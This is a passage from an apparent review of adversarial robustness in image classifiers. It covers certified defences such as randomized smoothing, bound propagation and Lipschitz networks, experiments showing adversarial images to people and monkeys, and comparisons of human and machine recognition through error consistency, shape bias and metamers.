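A radius of 1.16 is more than twice the usual L2 budget of 0.5, but it doesn't fully cover the more common L∞ budget of 8/255, which allows changes to a CIFAR image with an L2 length of up to 1.74. The certificate covers L∞ changes only up to 1.16/√3,072, or about 5.3/255. To cover 8/255 with the same noise, the winning class would need about 99.975% of the vote.

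Converting an L2 guarantee to an L∞ guarantee weakens it much more for larger pictures. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, an L2 radius of 1 guarantees stability only for L∞ changes up to 0.66/255, which is less than the smallest step in an ordinary image file. A guarantee for the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require an L2 radius of about 6.1.

More noise gives larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images to reduce this problem. With σ = 0.25, their ImageNet classifier had 67% clean accuracy, and it was both correct and provably stable at radius 0.5 on 49% of test images, a figure called certified accuracy. With σ = 1, clean accuracy fell to 44%, and certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, while predicting a label without a certificate took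 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies. With so few copies, the classifier abstained on 12% of images, and an attacker could force more abstentions by making the vote close.

Later researchers improved the base classifier. Some put a diffusion model in front of it to remove the noise, much as DiffPure does. Attackers broke DiffPure, but the smoothing proof still holds because it applies to the diffusion model and classifier together as one base classifier. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) trains a single network to do both jobs. It certified 51.2% of ImageNet test pictures at radius 1, compared with 37% for Cohen and colleagues. It took 1 minute 41 seconds per picture, while an earlier diffusion method needed up to 52 minutes.

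### Bound propagation

Bound propagation follows ranges of numbers through a network. In the simplest version, interval bound propagation, each pixel value becomes a range, such as 0.47 to 0.53, and the method computes lower and upper bounds on every activation, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no L∞ change within the budget can alter the answer. The ranges are wider than necessary because the method ignores how activations depend on each other. For instance, x − x is always zero, but if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors grow as the ranges pass through more layers.

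Researchers therefore train networks to keep the ranges narrow, by including in the training loss the worst case that the ranges allow. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) combined this loss with another that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" on attacked images. They checked the finished network with a slower but more exact verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it had 35.84% certified accuracy and 53.69% clean accuracy. The teacher, which had the same design, had 73.55% clean accuracy, so making the network provable lowered its clean accuracy by almost 20 points.

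Progress at this budget has been slow. RobustBench lists a small network from 2020 that already had 32.24% certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned old and new methods in the same way and found only modest differences between them at 8/255. They also found that researchers commonly choose training settings using the test images, and that results were worse when the settings were chosen using separate images. The proofs for individual images remain valid, but the published percentages overstate certified accuracy on new images. According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), differences in certified accuracy between random starting points are also larger than most published improvements.

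### Lipschitz-limited networks

A Lipschitz-limited network has a known maximum rate, L, at which its scores can change as the image changes. For L2 changes, the certified radius is

R = (s₁ − s₂) / (√2 · L)

where s₁ and s₂ are the highest and second-highest scores. Multiplying the limits of all the layers gives a valid L for the whole network, but for an ordinary network the product is usually enormous. Designers therefore build each layer from operations that never increase the distance between two inputs, such as rotations, which makes L equal to 1. Computing the certificate then takes a single run of the network and involves no chance. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2 between its top two scores but lost it within a distance of about 0.07, while a Lipschitz-limited network had a certified radius of 0.24.

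The restriction makes it harder to fit complicated data. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes the largest networks of this kind, with up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, its best network for a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) had 57.0% clean accuracy, and its best for a radius of 1 had 41.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50, which is far smaller, has 76.52%. The loss of accuracy is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where training with generated images brought clean accuracy to 92.7%. Standard transformers can't easily improve these results because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

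### Certified scores beside tested scores

The table compares leading certified results with AutoAttack scores of strong adversarially trained networks under the same norm and budget, where available.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Method | Certified accuracy | Tested accuracy of a strong network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 2/255 | Bound propagation, Melis and colleagues | 65.08% | 91.74% |
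| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | Bound propagation, Melis and colleagues | 35.84% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.14 | Lipschitz-limited, Hu and colleagues | 81.7% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.42 | Lipschitz-limited, Hu and colleagues | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.5 | Smoothing, *Robust Representation Consistency Model* | 61.4% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet | L2 0.14 | Lipschitz-limited, Hu and colleagues | 41.2% | – |
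| ImageNet | L2 0.5 | Smoothing, *Robust Representation Consistency Model* | 64.0% | – |
| ImageNet | L2 1 | Lipschitz-limited, Hu and colleagues | 22.4% | – |
| ImageNet | L2 1 | Smoothing, *Robust Representation Consistency Model* | 51.2% | – |

*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports 41.78% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which is higher than the 2026 figure. The result is for SortNet, a specialised Lipschitz-limited network, trained with generated images. It is still 33 points below the best tested score.

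Smoothing is well ahead on ImageNet, but each certificate needs up to 100,000 runs of the network and has a small chance of being wrong. The smoothing scores come from 500 test pictures per dataset, so their standard error is about two points. The table has no direct comparison with tested accuracy for ImageNet because RobustBench ranks ImageNet models at L∞ 4/255, and none of the L2 radii in the table is nearly large enough to cover that budget.

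### Limits of a certificate

A certificate applies only to changes within its radius, measured by its norm. Brightening every value of a CIFAR picture by 0.03 is barely noticeable, but the change has an L2 length of 1.66, which is outside the certified radius of 1.16 in the example. A certificate for small pixel changes also does not guarantee anything about a rotated object or a sticker on a road sign, unless the resulting change in the pixels falls within the radius.

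The certified answer can also be wrong. If 99% of the noisy copies of a frog picture come out as "truck", the smoothed classifier certifies "truck" with the same radius of 1.16 that it would give "frog". Certified accuracy leaves out such cases because test images have known labels, but the user of a deployed system has no label to check. Keeping the same answer can even be a mistake if the allowed change is large enough to alter what people see.

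A proof about a network also depends on the software that carries it out. Brau and colleagues describe exploitable errors found in one published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance. One common source of error is an estimate of the Lipschitz constant that approaches the true value from below. If the calculation stops early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius is too large. Attacks are therefore still useful for testing certificates. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) applied AutoAttack to its own certified network. Accuracy under attack was above the certified accuracy at every perturbation size tested, as it must be if the certificates are correct.

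### Why certified accuracy is lower than tested accuracy

Certified accuracy could be lower than tested scores because the bounds are too loose, because the networks that researchers can certify are weaker, or because attacks miss errors and make tested scores too high. Results from Melis and colleagues help to distinguish between these explanations for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where their certified accuracy is 39 points below the best tested score.

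The certified network scored 36.69% under AutoAttack, only 0.85 points above its certified accuracy, so loose bounds and missed attacks together account for less than one point of the gap for this network. The teacher scored 41.99% on the same test, so training for provability lowered tested accuracy by about five points. The remaining 33 points are the difference between the teacher, a seven-layer network, and a large vision transformer trained on many generated pictures. Most of the gap therefore comes from using weaker networks.

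Loose bounds may still be the underlying cause, because they are a large part of why researchers use such networks. Interval bounds get looser with depth, and even the small teacher was too hard to verify. Melis and colleagues put its certified accuracy at about zero after the verifier failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The teacher's true robust accuracy could still be almost anywhere between zero and 41.99%.

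Smoothing can use large networks, so its gap needs a different explanation. Its radius allows for the worst base classifier with a given vote, and real networks may be better behaved. The calculation also usually gives all the votes the winner did not get to a single rival. If the winner has 45% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, the simple formula certifies nothing, but a version that uses both shares gives a radius of 0.29 at σ = 0.5. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more efficient way to bound several classes at once. The paper found that better statistics did not fully explain the gap, and it derived larger radii by also using limits on how fast the base classifier's output can change.

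*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) also describes certificates as pessimistic. However, it compares certified accuracy under L2 with tested accuracy under L∞, so part of the difference it reports comes from the change of norm.

Missed attacks are the hardest of the three explanations to rule out. No one has proved that a new attack couldn't lower the scores of the best adversarially trained networks by tens of points, though the record of adversarial training so far makes such a drop unlikely. Settling the question would take either such an attack or a verifier that can prove robustness for large networks without retraining them.

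## People and monkeys shown adversarial images

The argument that human vision proves that robust recognition is possible assumes that small changes to an image do not fool people. Hardly anyone had tested that assumption carefully before 2018.

Experimenters cannot compute how a person's answer depends on each pixel, so they usually test people with a transfer attack, in which they show people images made to mislead networks. Transfer attacks tend to make the target look more robust than it is, as they did with the network that Mądry and colleagues trained.

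Human mistakes are hard to define because people supply the correct labels. If everyone who looks at an altered photograph of a cat sees a dog, the change may have fooled them, or the picture may now show a dog. Most experimenters treat the original photograph's label as the correct answer, which works well only when the change is small.

### Very brief viewing

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random black and white patterns. Under these conditions people make some mistakes even on ordinary photographs, so small effects can be measured. The short exposure also leaves little time for later stages of visual processing to send signals back to earlier ones. This makes the brain work more like the networks in the experiment,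 which pass signals in only one direction.

In each session, people chose between two answers: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Elsayed and colleagues altered each photograph to make ten networks at once favour the wrong answer. They gave each network an extra layer that imitates the eye's loss of sharpness away from the centre of gaze. They changed each pixel value by up to 32/255, eight times the standard limit for ImageNet, and people could see the change.

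As a control, the experimenters turned the same change upside down before adding it to the photograph, which keeps its size and texture but removes nearly all of its effect on networks. People made more errors with the upright version than with the flipped one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) analyzed the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and found an increase of between 4 and 9 percentage points. The attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time against two networks that were not used to make them.

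In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, people had to choose between cat and dog after seeing an image of an aeroplane altered by 40/255 towards "dog". They chose the attacker's target more often than chance for all three pairs of classes. A general loss of image quality would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

Elsayed and colleagues say that people without a time limit generally still saw the original object. But when Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time for the cat-or-dog task, their error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial change and 8.9% with the control. A change this large may hide the parts of a picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, which could also explain some of the effect in brief viewing.

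### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people can see why a network gives a strange answer. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments with no time limit. In most, participants learned that a machine had given each picture a surprising label, and they had to guess that label.

Few of the pictures were adversarial examples in the usual sense. Many were "fooling" images, which are abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently labels as an object. Others were handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels altered, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading textures.

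Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often the average person agreed with the network.

| Pictures and choice of answers | People who agreed above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
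| Fooling patterns: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns: 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static: eight pictures to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
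| Textured 3D objects: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The first measure overstates how much people agreed with the network. In the two experiments with 48 labels, a person who matched the network on only two of the 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it, and so did half of those who matched it once. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that blindfolded participants would have scored about 45% on this measure. None of the 335 people in these experiments matched the network on half of the pictures.

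Dujmović and colleagues then tested how much people's agreement with the network depended on the wrong answers offered. The network labels one picture of a bright orange curve "volcano". People can easily pick "volcano" from a list of unrelated objects, but not when the alternatives are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which could also produce an orange curve. Across ten pictures, agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with similar-looking ones (chance was 25%). They also made new static images with a standard attack, and agreement on those was no better than chance.

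Their results are strong evidence against the idea that people and networks identify these pictures in the same way. Some resemblance remains, since a few pictures do look like their labels, including one of a chain-link fence. But guessing that a machine might call a yellow blob a bagel is different from mistaking it for one. Zhou and Firestone make a similar distinction themselves, pointing out that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. They also doubt that people could guess the label when an attack makes tiny changes to every pixel, as in a well-known picture of a panda that a network calls a gibbon.

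### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues used changes of 2/255 to 16/255, much smaller than those Elsayed's group used, and let people look for as long as they liked. About 390 people took part online in each of three main experiments. They saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side and chose the copy that looked more like, say, a cat. Both copies showed the same object, so people could not choose between them based on the object itself.

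Each experiment used a different comparison:

- One copy made networks more confident in the photograph's true class, and the other made them less confident. People chose the predicted copy about 54% of the time, averaged over the four sizes of change.
- One copy carried a change towards a wrong class, and the other carried the mirror image of that change. People chose the predicted copy about 56% of the time.
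- One copy carried a change towards one wrong class, such as "cat", and the other towards a different wrong class, such as "truck". The result was again about 56%.

The last comparison is the most convincing. People looked for the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others. If they had just preferred the sharper or less distorted copy, they would have chosen the same one for both questions.

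The effect was still detectable at 2/255. At that size, people in the last experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the images. If people otherwise chose at random, the change determined about one in 25 of their choices and about seven in ten of the network's.

When people had to name a single altered picture, they made few errors even at 16/255. These results therefore show a bias in people's perception rather than adversarial examples in the usual sense. They suggest that people are slightly sensitive to some of the faint patterns that networks rely on. Ilyas and colleagues described such patterns as useful to networks but invisible to people, though "nearly invisible" may be more accurate.

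In another experiment, 396 people compared images made with transformers and images made with convolutional networks, both at 16/255, and chose the transformers' images as the better match for the target class about 60% of the time. The transformers' changes followed the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to prefer the copy whose change contained more edges.

### Images made with robust networks

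The networks used to produce these small effects all had ordinary training or something close to it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got far larger effects by attacking adversarially trained networks.

They showed 119 people altered photographs online, each for 200 milliseconds, without the flashing patterns that Elsayed's group had used. People then chose one of nine answers: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. The changes had an L2 length of up to 30, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random noise of length 30 does not stop people from recognising a picture.

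People's answers hardly changed when the attack used an ordinary ResNet-50, but when it used a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original photograph. Gaziv and colleagues could also steer people toward a chosen answer. When the change to the image had length 30, people gave the target answer 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, with the same limit on the total change, did not have this effect.

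Gaziv and colleagues varied the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds, which barely changed the results. The effect also appeared with other starting pictures, including photographs from social media (55%) and pure noise (70%). Robust networks were still easier to fool than people, who needed changes about twice as large for the same disruption.

A length of 30 is large by the field's standards. It amounts to a typical change of about 20/255 in each pixel value, while the usual ImageNet budget allows a length of at most about 6.1. But weaker effects began at much shorter lengths, with people's choice of the target answer rising by more than 10% at a length of about 9.

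This experiment is the strongest evidence that modest changes to an image can alter people's answers, but also the hardest to interpret. Attacks on robust networks tend to add features that people recognise, such as the outline of a beak. These changes may exploit a weakness in human vision, or they may be an efficient way to draw a bird over a dog. Gaziv and colleagues call the altered images "wormholes" between categories. They leave open whether every image has one nearby and whether different people share the same ones.

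### Neurons in the monkey brain

Experimenters can get closer to a white-box attack by recording from the brain. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. They used implanted electrodes and showed the monkey each picture for 100 milliseconds.

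They measured the sensitivity of a site as

s(ε) = average over images of [ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ

where r is the number of nerve impulses between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appears, and σ is how much r normally varies from one unaltered picture to another. A sensitivity of 1 means that the worst small change moves the response as much as a typical change of picture would.

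To find damaging changes, they needed a substitute for the brain's gradients:

1. Fit a robust network to predict the response of each site.
2. Use the network's gradients to design a change that should raise or lower the response of one site as far as possible.
3. Show the monkey the original and altered pictures, and record the real responses.
4. Retrain the network on these recordings, and repeat the next day with new pictures.

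They continued for six days. A change with an L2 length of 1 is smaller than turning one pixel from black to white, and people barely notice it. The effect of such changes on the real neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last. Random noise and blends with other photographs had much weaker effects.

The monkey's neurons were about ten times less sensitive than the units in the final layers of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the units in adversarially trained networks. The method also tended to make the neurons look less sensitive, because Guo and colleagues attacked the networks with exact gradients and the neurons with an imperfect model.

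Small changes to a picture could also undo a site's apparent preference for certain objects. Changes with an average length of 4 were enough to raise the response to a normally weak picture to the level of the site's preferred category. At length 10, such pictures produced about 310 impulses per second, compared with 216 for the preferred category.

These findings don't show that the monkey would have mistaken one object for another. Each attack targeted a single site, but recognition depends on many. The altered pictures usually did not look like the category that site normally responds to most, so one site can respond very strongly without a matching change in what people see. The recordings also cover only the first fraction of a second, before slower feedback could have had much influence.

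Veerabadran and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Yuan and colleagues that connected neurons with behaviour. Yuan's group fitted a network to face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to alter pictures towards a chosen category. Both monkeys and people responded as predicted, but the changes were easy to see.

Researchers have continued to study how images can steer neural activity. Reznik and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Gaziv and colleagues in which images made with robust networks also had their intended effects on the primate cortex. They also cite a 2026 comparison by Prince and colleagues in which adversarially trained networks gave stronger control over neurons than ordinary ones did.

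### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

If an attack on a robust network can change what people see, some images in the standard benchmarks may have the wrong label. An adversarial image is called invalid if people no longer see it as belonging to its original class. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images in CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255.

AutoAttack had defeated their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified all 2,629 attacked images at their own pace over several days, marking their confidence in each answer as low or high. They also classified the original versions. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, classified the attacked images too.

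The three people were 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%, close to the plateau in their scaling law. They assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right. The estimate implies that the three people classified about 64% of the 2,629 difficult images correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-4.

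The attack accounts for only part of the missing 9.54%. The reported drop implies that the three people also misclassified more than a tenth of the original images, which accounts for roughly a third of the shortfall. The network tends to fail on pictures that were already hard to recognise.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 (7.3% of the whole test set) were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced something that looked like another class. The other invalid images no longer showed any clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

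This result counts against the claim that people are fully robust, because even with unlimited time they mislabeled some pictures after changes within the standard budget. It also means that 100% is the wrong goal for this benchmark, since a network that labeled the pictures exactly as people do would score lower. However, the 90.46% does not measure human robust accuracy, because the attack searched individually for each network mistake but never for human ones. An attack designed for people might reduce their accuracy further.

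The test has serious limits. Three people are too few to represent human vision, and these three knew the purpose of the study and had an interest in its outcome. The web page also showed them their running score. They did not classify images with random noise of the same size, so the results do not separate the effect of the attack from the effect of any disturbance to a 32-by-32-pixel picture. The rule for invalid images does not depend on the originals, so some of the 727 may have been unrecognisable before the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues have put some of the images into a public quiz so that others can check their estimates.

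The evidence that invalid images exist is much stronger than the evidence for how many there are. Anyone can look at the published examples, and Gaziv's group found similar effects with 119 people and larger photographs. A better estimate of the number would need many judges who do not know which images an attack has altered.

### Whether people notice the changes

Noticing a change to an image and being misled by it are separate effects, and either can happen without the other. Whether people notice a change matters most for "unrestricted" attacks, which set no limit on pixel changes. These attacks recolour parts of a picture or redraw them with a diffusion model, and their designers often claim that the results look natural.

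Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested six such attacks on ImageNet photographs, three based on colour and three on diffusion models. Their 346 participants first had to pass a test for colour blindness and show that they understood the task. They then rated how likely each picture was to be a modified one. People are sometimes suspicious of ordinary photographs too, so the test compares average ratings:

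|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

Here R is the rating, x is an original image and x′ is an altered one. With a tolerance Δ of 0.2, none of the six attacks counted as unnoticeable. GPT-4o consistently flagged the altered images from only four of the six, so it cannot yet replace human judges.

This is a good reason to distrust claims of invisibility that rest on a few sample pictures or an automatic measure of similarity. It does not apply directly to the small pixel changes in the standard benchmarks, which Fazlija and colleagues did not test. Some of those changes are invisible. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the change in the panda picture is smaller than 1/255, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

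### What an attack on the brain could do

People may seem robust only because nobody can compute gradients through a brain. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that even people with unlimited time may be highly vulnerable to attacks that researchers cannot find using current networks. Attacks do have larger effects when the network used to design them is a better substitute for the brain. In Gaziv's experiment, attacks designed on ordinary networks hardly affected people, while those designed on robust networks changed most of their answers. In Guo's experiment, each day of recordings helped to produce stronger attacks on the same neurons. Robust networks are still imperfect substitutes, because their responses often differ from people's on images designed to expose such differences. With a better model of the brain, researchers might find smaller changes that work.

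Fort, who co-designed the multi-resolution ensemble, disagrees. He thinks no small change would make people see, for example, a cat as a rocket, and that even full access to the brain's gradients would not reveal one. If so, human vision differs from machine vision in some basic way. Elsayed and colleagues suggest this difference may arise because feedback within the visual system corrects errors when people have enough time. The experiments with small changes fit Fort's view fairly well. Veerabadran's participants rarely misnamed a picture, and the strongest effects in Gaziv's experiment came from changes several times larger than the standard budget.

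Those who think people are vulnerable to adversarial images have no example of a barely visible change making unhurried people confidently name an unrelated object, as happens with networks. All nine answers in Gaziv's experiment were animals, so it could not have shown people mistaking a cat for a rocket. The deceptive CIFAR-10 images come closest, but they are so small that pixel changes of 8/255 can be enough to draw part of another object. Evidence from single neurons in monkeys does not provide an example either, because nobody has shown that the same changes alter what the monkey recognises.

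Fort's claim covers every possible small change, but no one has searched seriously for a counterexample. Experimenters have tried only changes suggested by imperfect substitutes for the visual system. Surviving such attacks is weak evidence of robustness. Fort's own ensemble withstood AutoAttack far better than it withstood the attack that Zhang and colleagues designed for it. Fort also has to account for the deceptive CIFAR-10 images, either by arguing that the change is too large for such small pictures or by accepting that they now show something else.

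A fairer test could build on Guo's method. Experimenters could fit a network to people's answers, use it to design new changes within a small, fixed size limit, show the results to people without a time limit, and refit the network after each round. They would need large photographs, unrelated target classes and a separate group of people to judge whether the original object was still visible. If the error rate kept rising from round to round, that would cast serious doubt on Fort's claim. If it levelled off at a few percent while the network's predictions of people's answers kept improving, the claim would have much better support than it has now.

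## Whether human-like recognition and robustness go together

If networks are fragile because they recognise objects differently from people, a network with more human-like recognition might be robust. Training a network for robustness might also bring its recognition closer to that of people. To test either idea, researchers need ways to compare people and networks without using attacks.

### Accuracy and shared mistakes on distorted pictures

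The simplest way to compare people and networks is to show them the same distorted pictures and count the correct answers. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 networks on 17 kinds of altered photograph, including silhouettes, sketches and low-contrast pictures. Usually four to six people took each test, and both people and networks chose among 16 classes. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel cite this work as evidence that many leading networks already matched or exceeded the accuracy of people given a brief glance.

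Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also measured error consistency, the degree to which two observers are right and wrong on the same pictures:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. Suppose a person and a network each get 80% right. With independent mistakes, both would be right on 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 4%, so p_exp is 68%. If p_obs is 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when accuracies are equal, a κ of 0.5 is what a network would get by copying the person's result on half the pictures and answering independently on the rest.

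κ is harder to interpret when accuracies differ, because a network can look unlike people just by being better at the task. Suppose a network gets 95% of the pictures right, a person gets 50% right, and the person fails on every picture that the network gets wrong. They are both right or both wrong on 55% of the pictures, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so κ is only 0.1.

The measure is also noisy. Klein and colleagues resampled the 2021 data and could not reliably rank most of the networks. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to primate vision, a CLIP model had the highest error consistency with people, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second. The resampling did confirm that people's mistakes match other people's better than networks' mistakes do, though part of this gap may arise because people were closer in accuracy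 to each other than to the networks.

Many newer networks learn from billions of web images, which already include blurred and noisy pictures, so older tests that use such distortions no longer show how the networks handle something new. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions for *LAION-C* that rarely occur online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of unrelated small pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The others use shifted strips, bent vertical lines, overlapping geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. In a darkened laboratory, 19 people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 classes, giving 11,400 answers in total.

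The best of 58 networks did much better than the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and checkerboards. On the other three distortions the two were about level, though people beat every network on the strongest vertical lines. The best network could differ from one distortion to the next, so no single network necessarily matched people on all six. The comparison of 36 vision models described earlier also tested people, and *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that gaps between human and machine vision persist.

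Error consistency (κ) between people and networks on LAION-C ranged from 0 to 0.4, much as it had for older networks. Li and colleagues conclude that networks have become more accurate without becoming more human-like, and suspect that the networks use clues people ignore, such as background pixels. They may be right, but the best networks' higher accuracy would by itself lower κ on some distortions.

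### Shape and texture

In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues argued that standard networks recognise objects mainly by their surface texture. They made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with an elephant's skin. A system's shape bias is the fraction of its answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) gives shape biases of about 0.96 for adults, 0.90 for four-year-olds and 0.2 to 0.4 for typical networks. Geirhos and colleagues raised networks' shape bias by training them on photographs repainted in other styles, which makes texture a poor guide to the object. They reported that this also made the networks more robust to distortions such as noise.

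Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the claim that convolutional networks favour texture. Testing a network on pictures with conflicting cues shows which cue it follows, but it may still depend on the other. They instead weakened shape, texture or colour one at a time and measured how much recognition suffered. Convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline, and newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence.

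The two findings are easier to reconcile if networks recognise pieces of an object but make little use of how the pieces fit together. Lu and colleagues tested whether networks recognise whole shapes by using scenes whose contents are arranged to form a hidden object. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden object 8.7% of the time. A version trained on repainted photographs reached only 14.3%, although it does well on the shape-bias test. A high shape bias is therefore weak evidence that a network recognises whole shapes as people do.

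### Pictures that only a network can recognise

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied the reverse of an ordinary attack, in which a large change to the picture leaves the network's correct answer intact. At each step the attack lowers the loss for the correct class and, if the picture is too close to the original, moves it back out to a minimum L2 distance.

On CIFAR-10, the network stayed 100% correct, with almost complete confidence, even after changes of L2 length 16, which is 32 times the usual budget. Five people naming the same kind of picture got 85% right without any change, 63% at length 5 and 8% at length 16. These figures are rough, and the last rests on only 12 answers. Random noise of length 16 reduced people's accuracy to 5%, so the attack does not seem to exploit a special weakness in human vision. The difference is in the network, which still confidently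 labels a picture as a cat when it looks like coloured static to people.

Some information about the class survives in these pictures. A second network, not used in the attack, classified 48.5% of them correctly at length 16, compared with only 14.5% of those with random noise. This information resembles the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, which networks can use but people can't see. Adversarial training did not help, since a network with 45% robust accuracy also kept its original answers when Borji attacked it in the same way.

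Adversarial training only teaches a network to keep its answer while people can still see the object. To recognise objects as people do, a network would also have to drop its answer, or at least become less confident, once people could no longer see the object. The large perceptual manifolds that Salvatore and colleagues measured also suggest that networks accept far too many images.

### Metamers

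Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for the same problem inside networks. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system treats as identical. To most people, for example, a mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light. Feather and colleagues made metamers for individual layers of a network:

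1. Record a layer's activations for a natural picture.
2. Start from random noise and adjust its pixels until the layer's activations are nearly the same.
3. Check that the network gives both pictures the same class.
4. Ask people to assign the new picture to one of 16 classes.

If a layer discards only details that do not matter to people, they should still recognise the object in that layer's metamers. They usually did for early layers, because those metamers looked much like the original pictures. For the last layers of ten standard networks, people did little better than guessing, and many of the metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. Networks trained on repainted photographs did too, so a preference for texture does not explain why people failed to recognise the metamers.

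Every version of adversarial training that Feather and colleagues tried made metamers easier to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size did not. People still recognised the late-layer metamers less well than natural pictures. Across 26 visual networks, robustness and recognisability correlated at 0.73, but mostly because adversarially trained networks differed from the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Something about adversarial training makes networks more human-like in this respect, but a network's robustness score doesn't reliably predict how much.

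Other networks also generally failed to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers. Much of what such a network discards is therefore peculiar to that network, and adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities. However, the test can only show that a network differs from human vision, not that it matches it, because a system that copied its input unchanged would have perfectly recognisable metamers but could not recognise anything.

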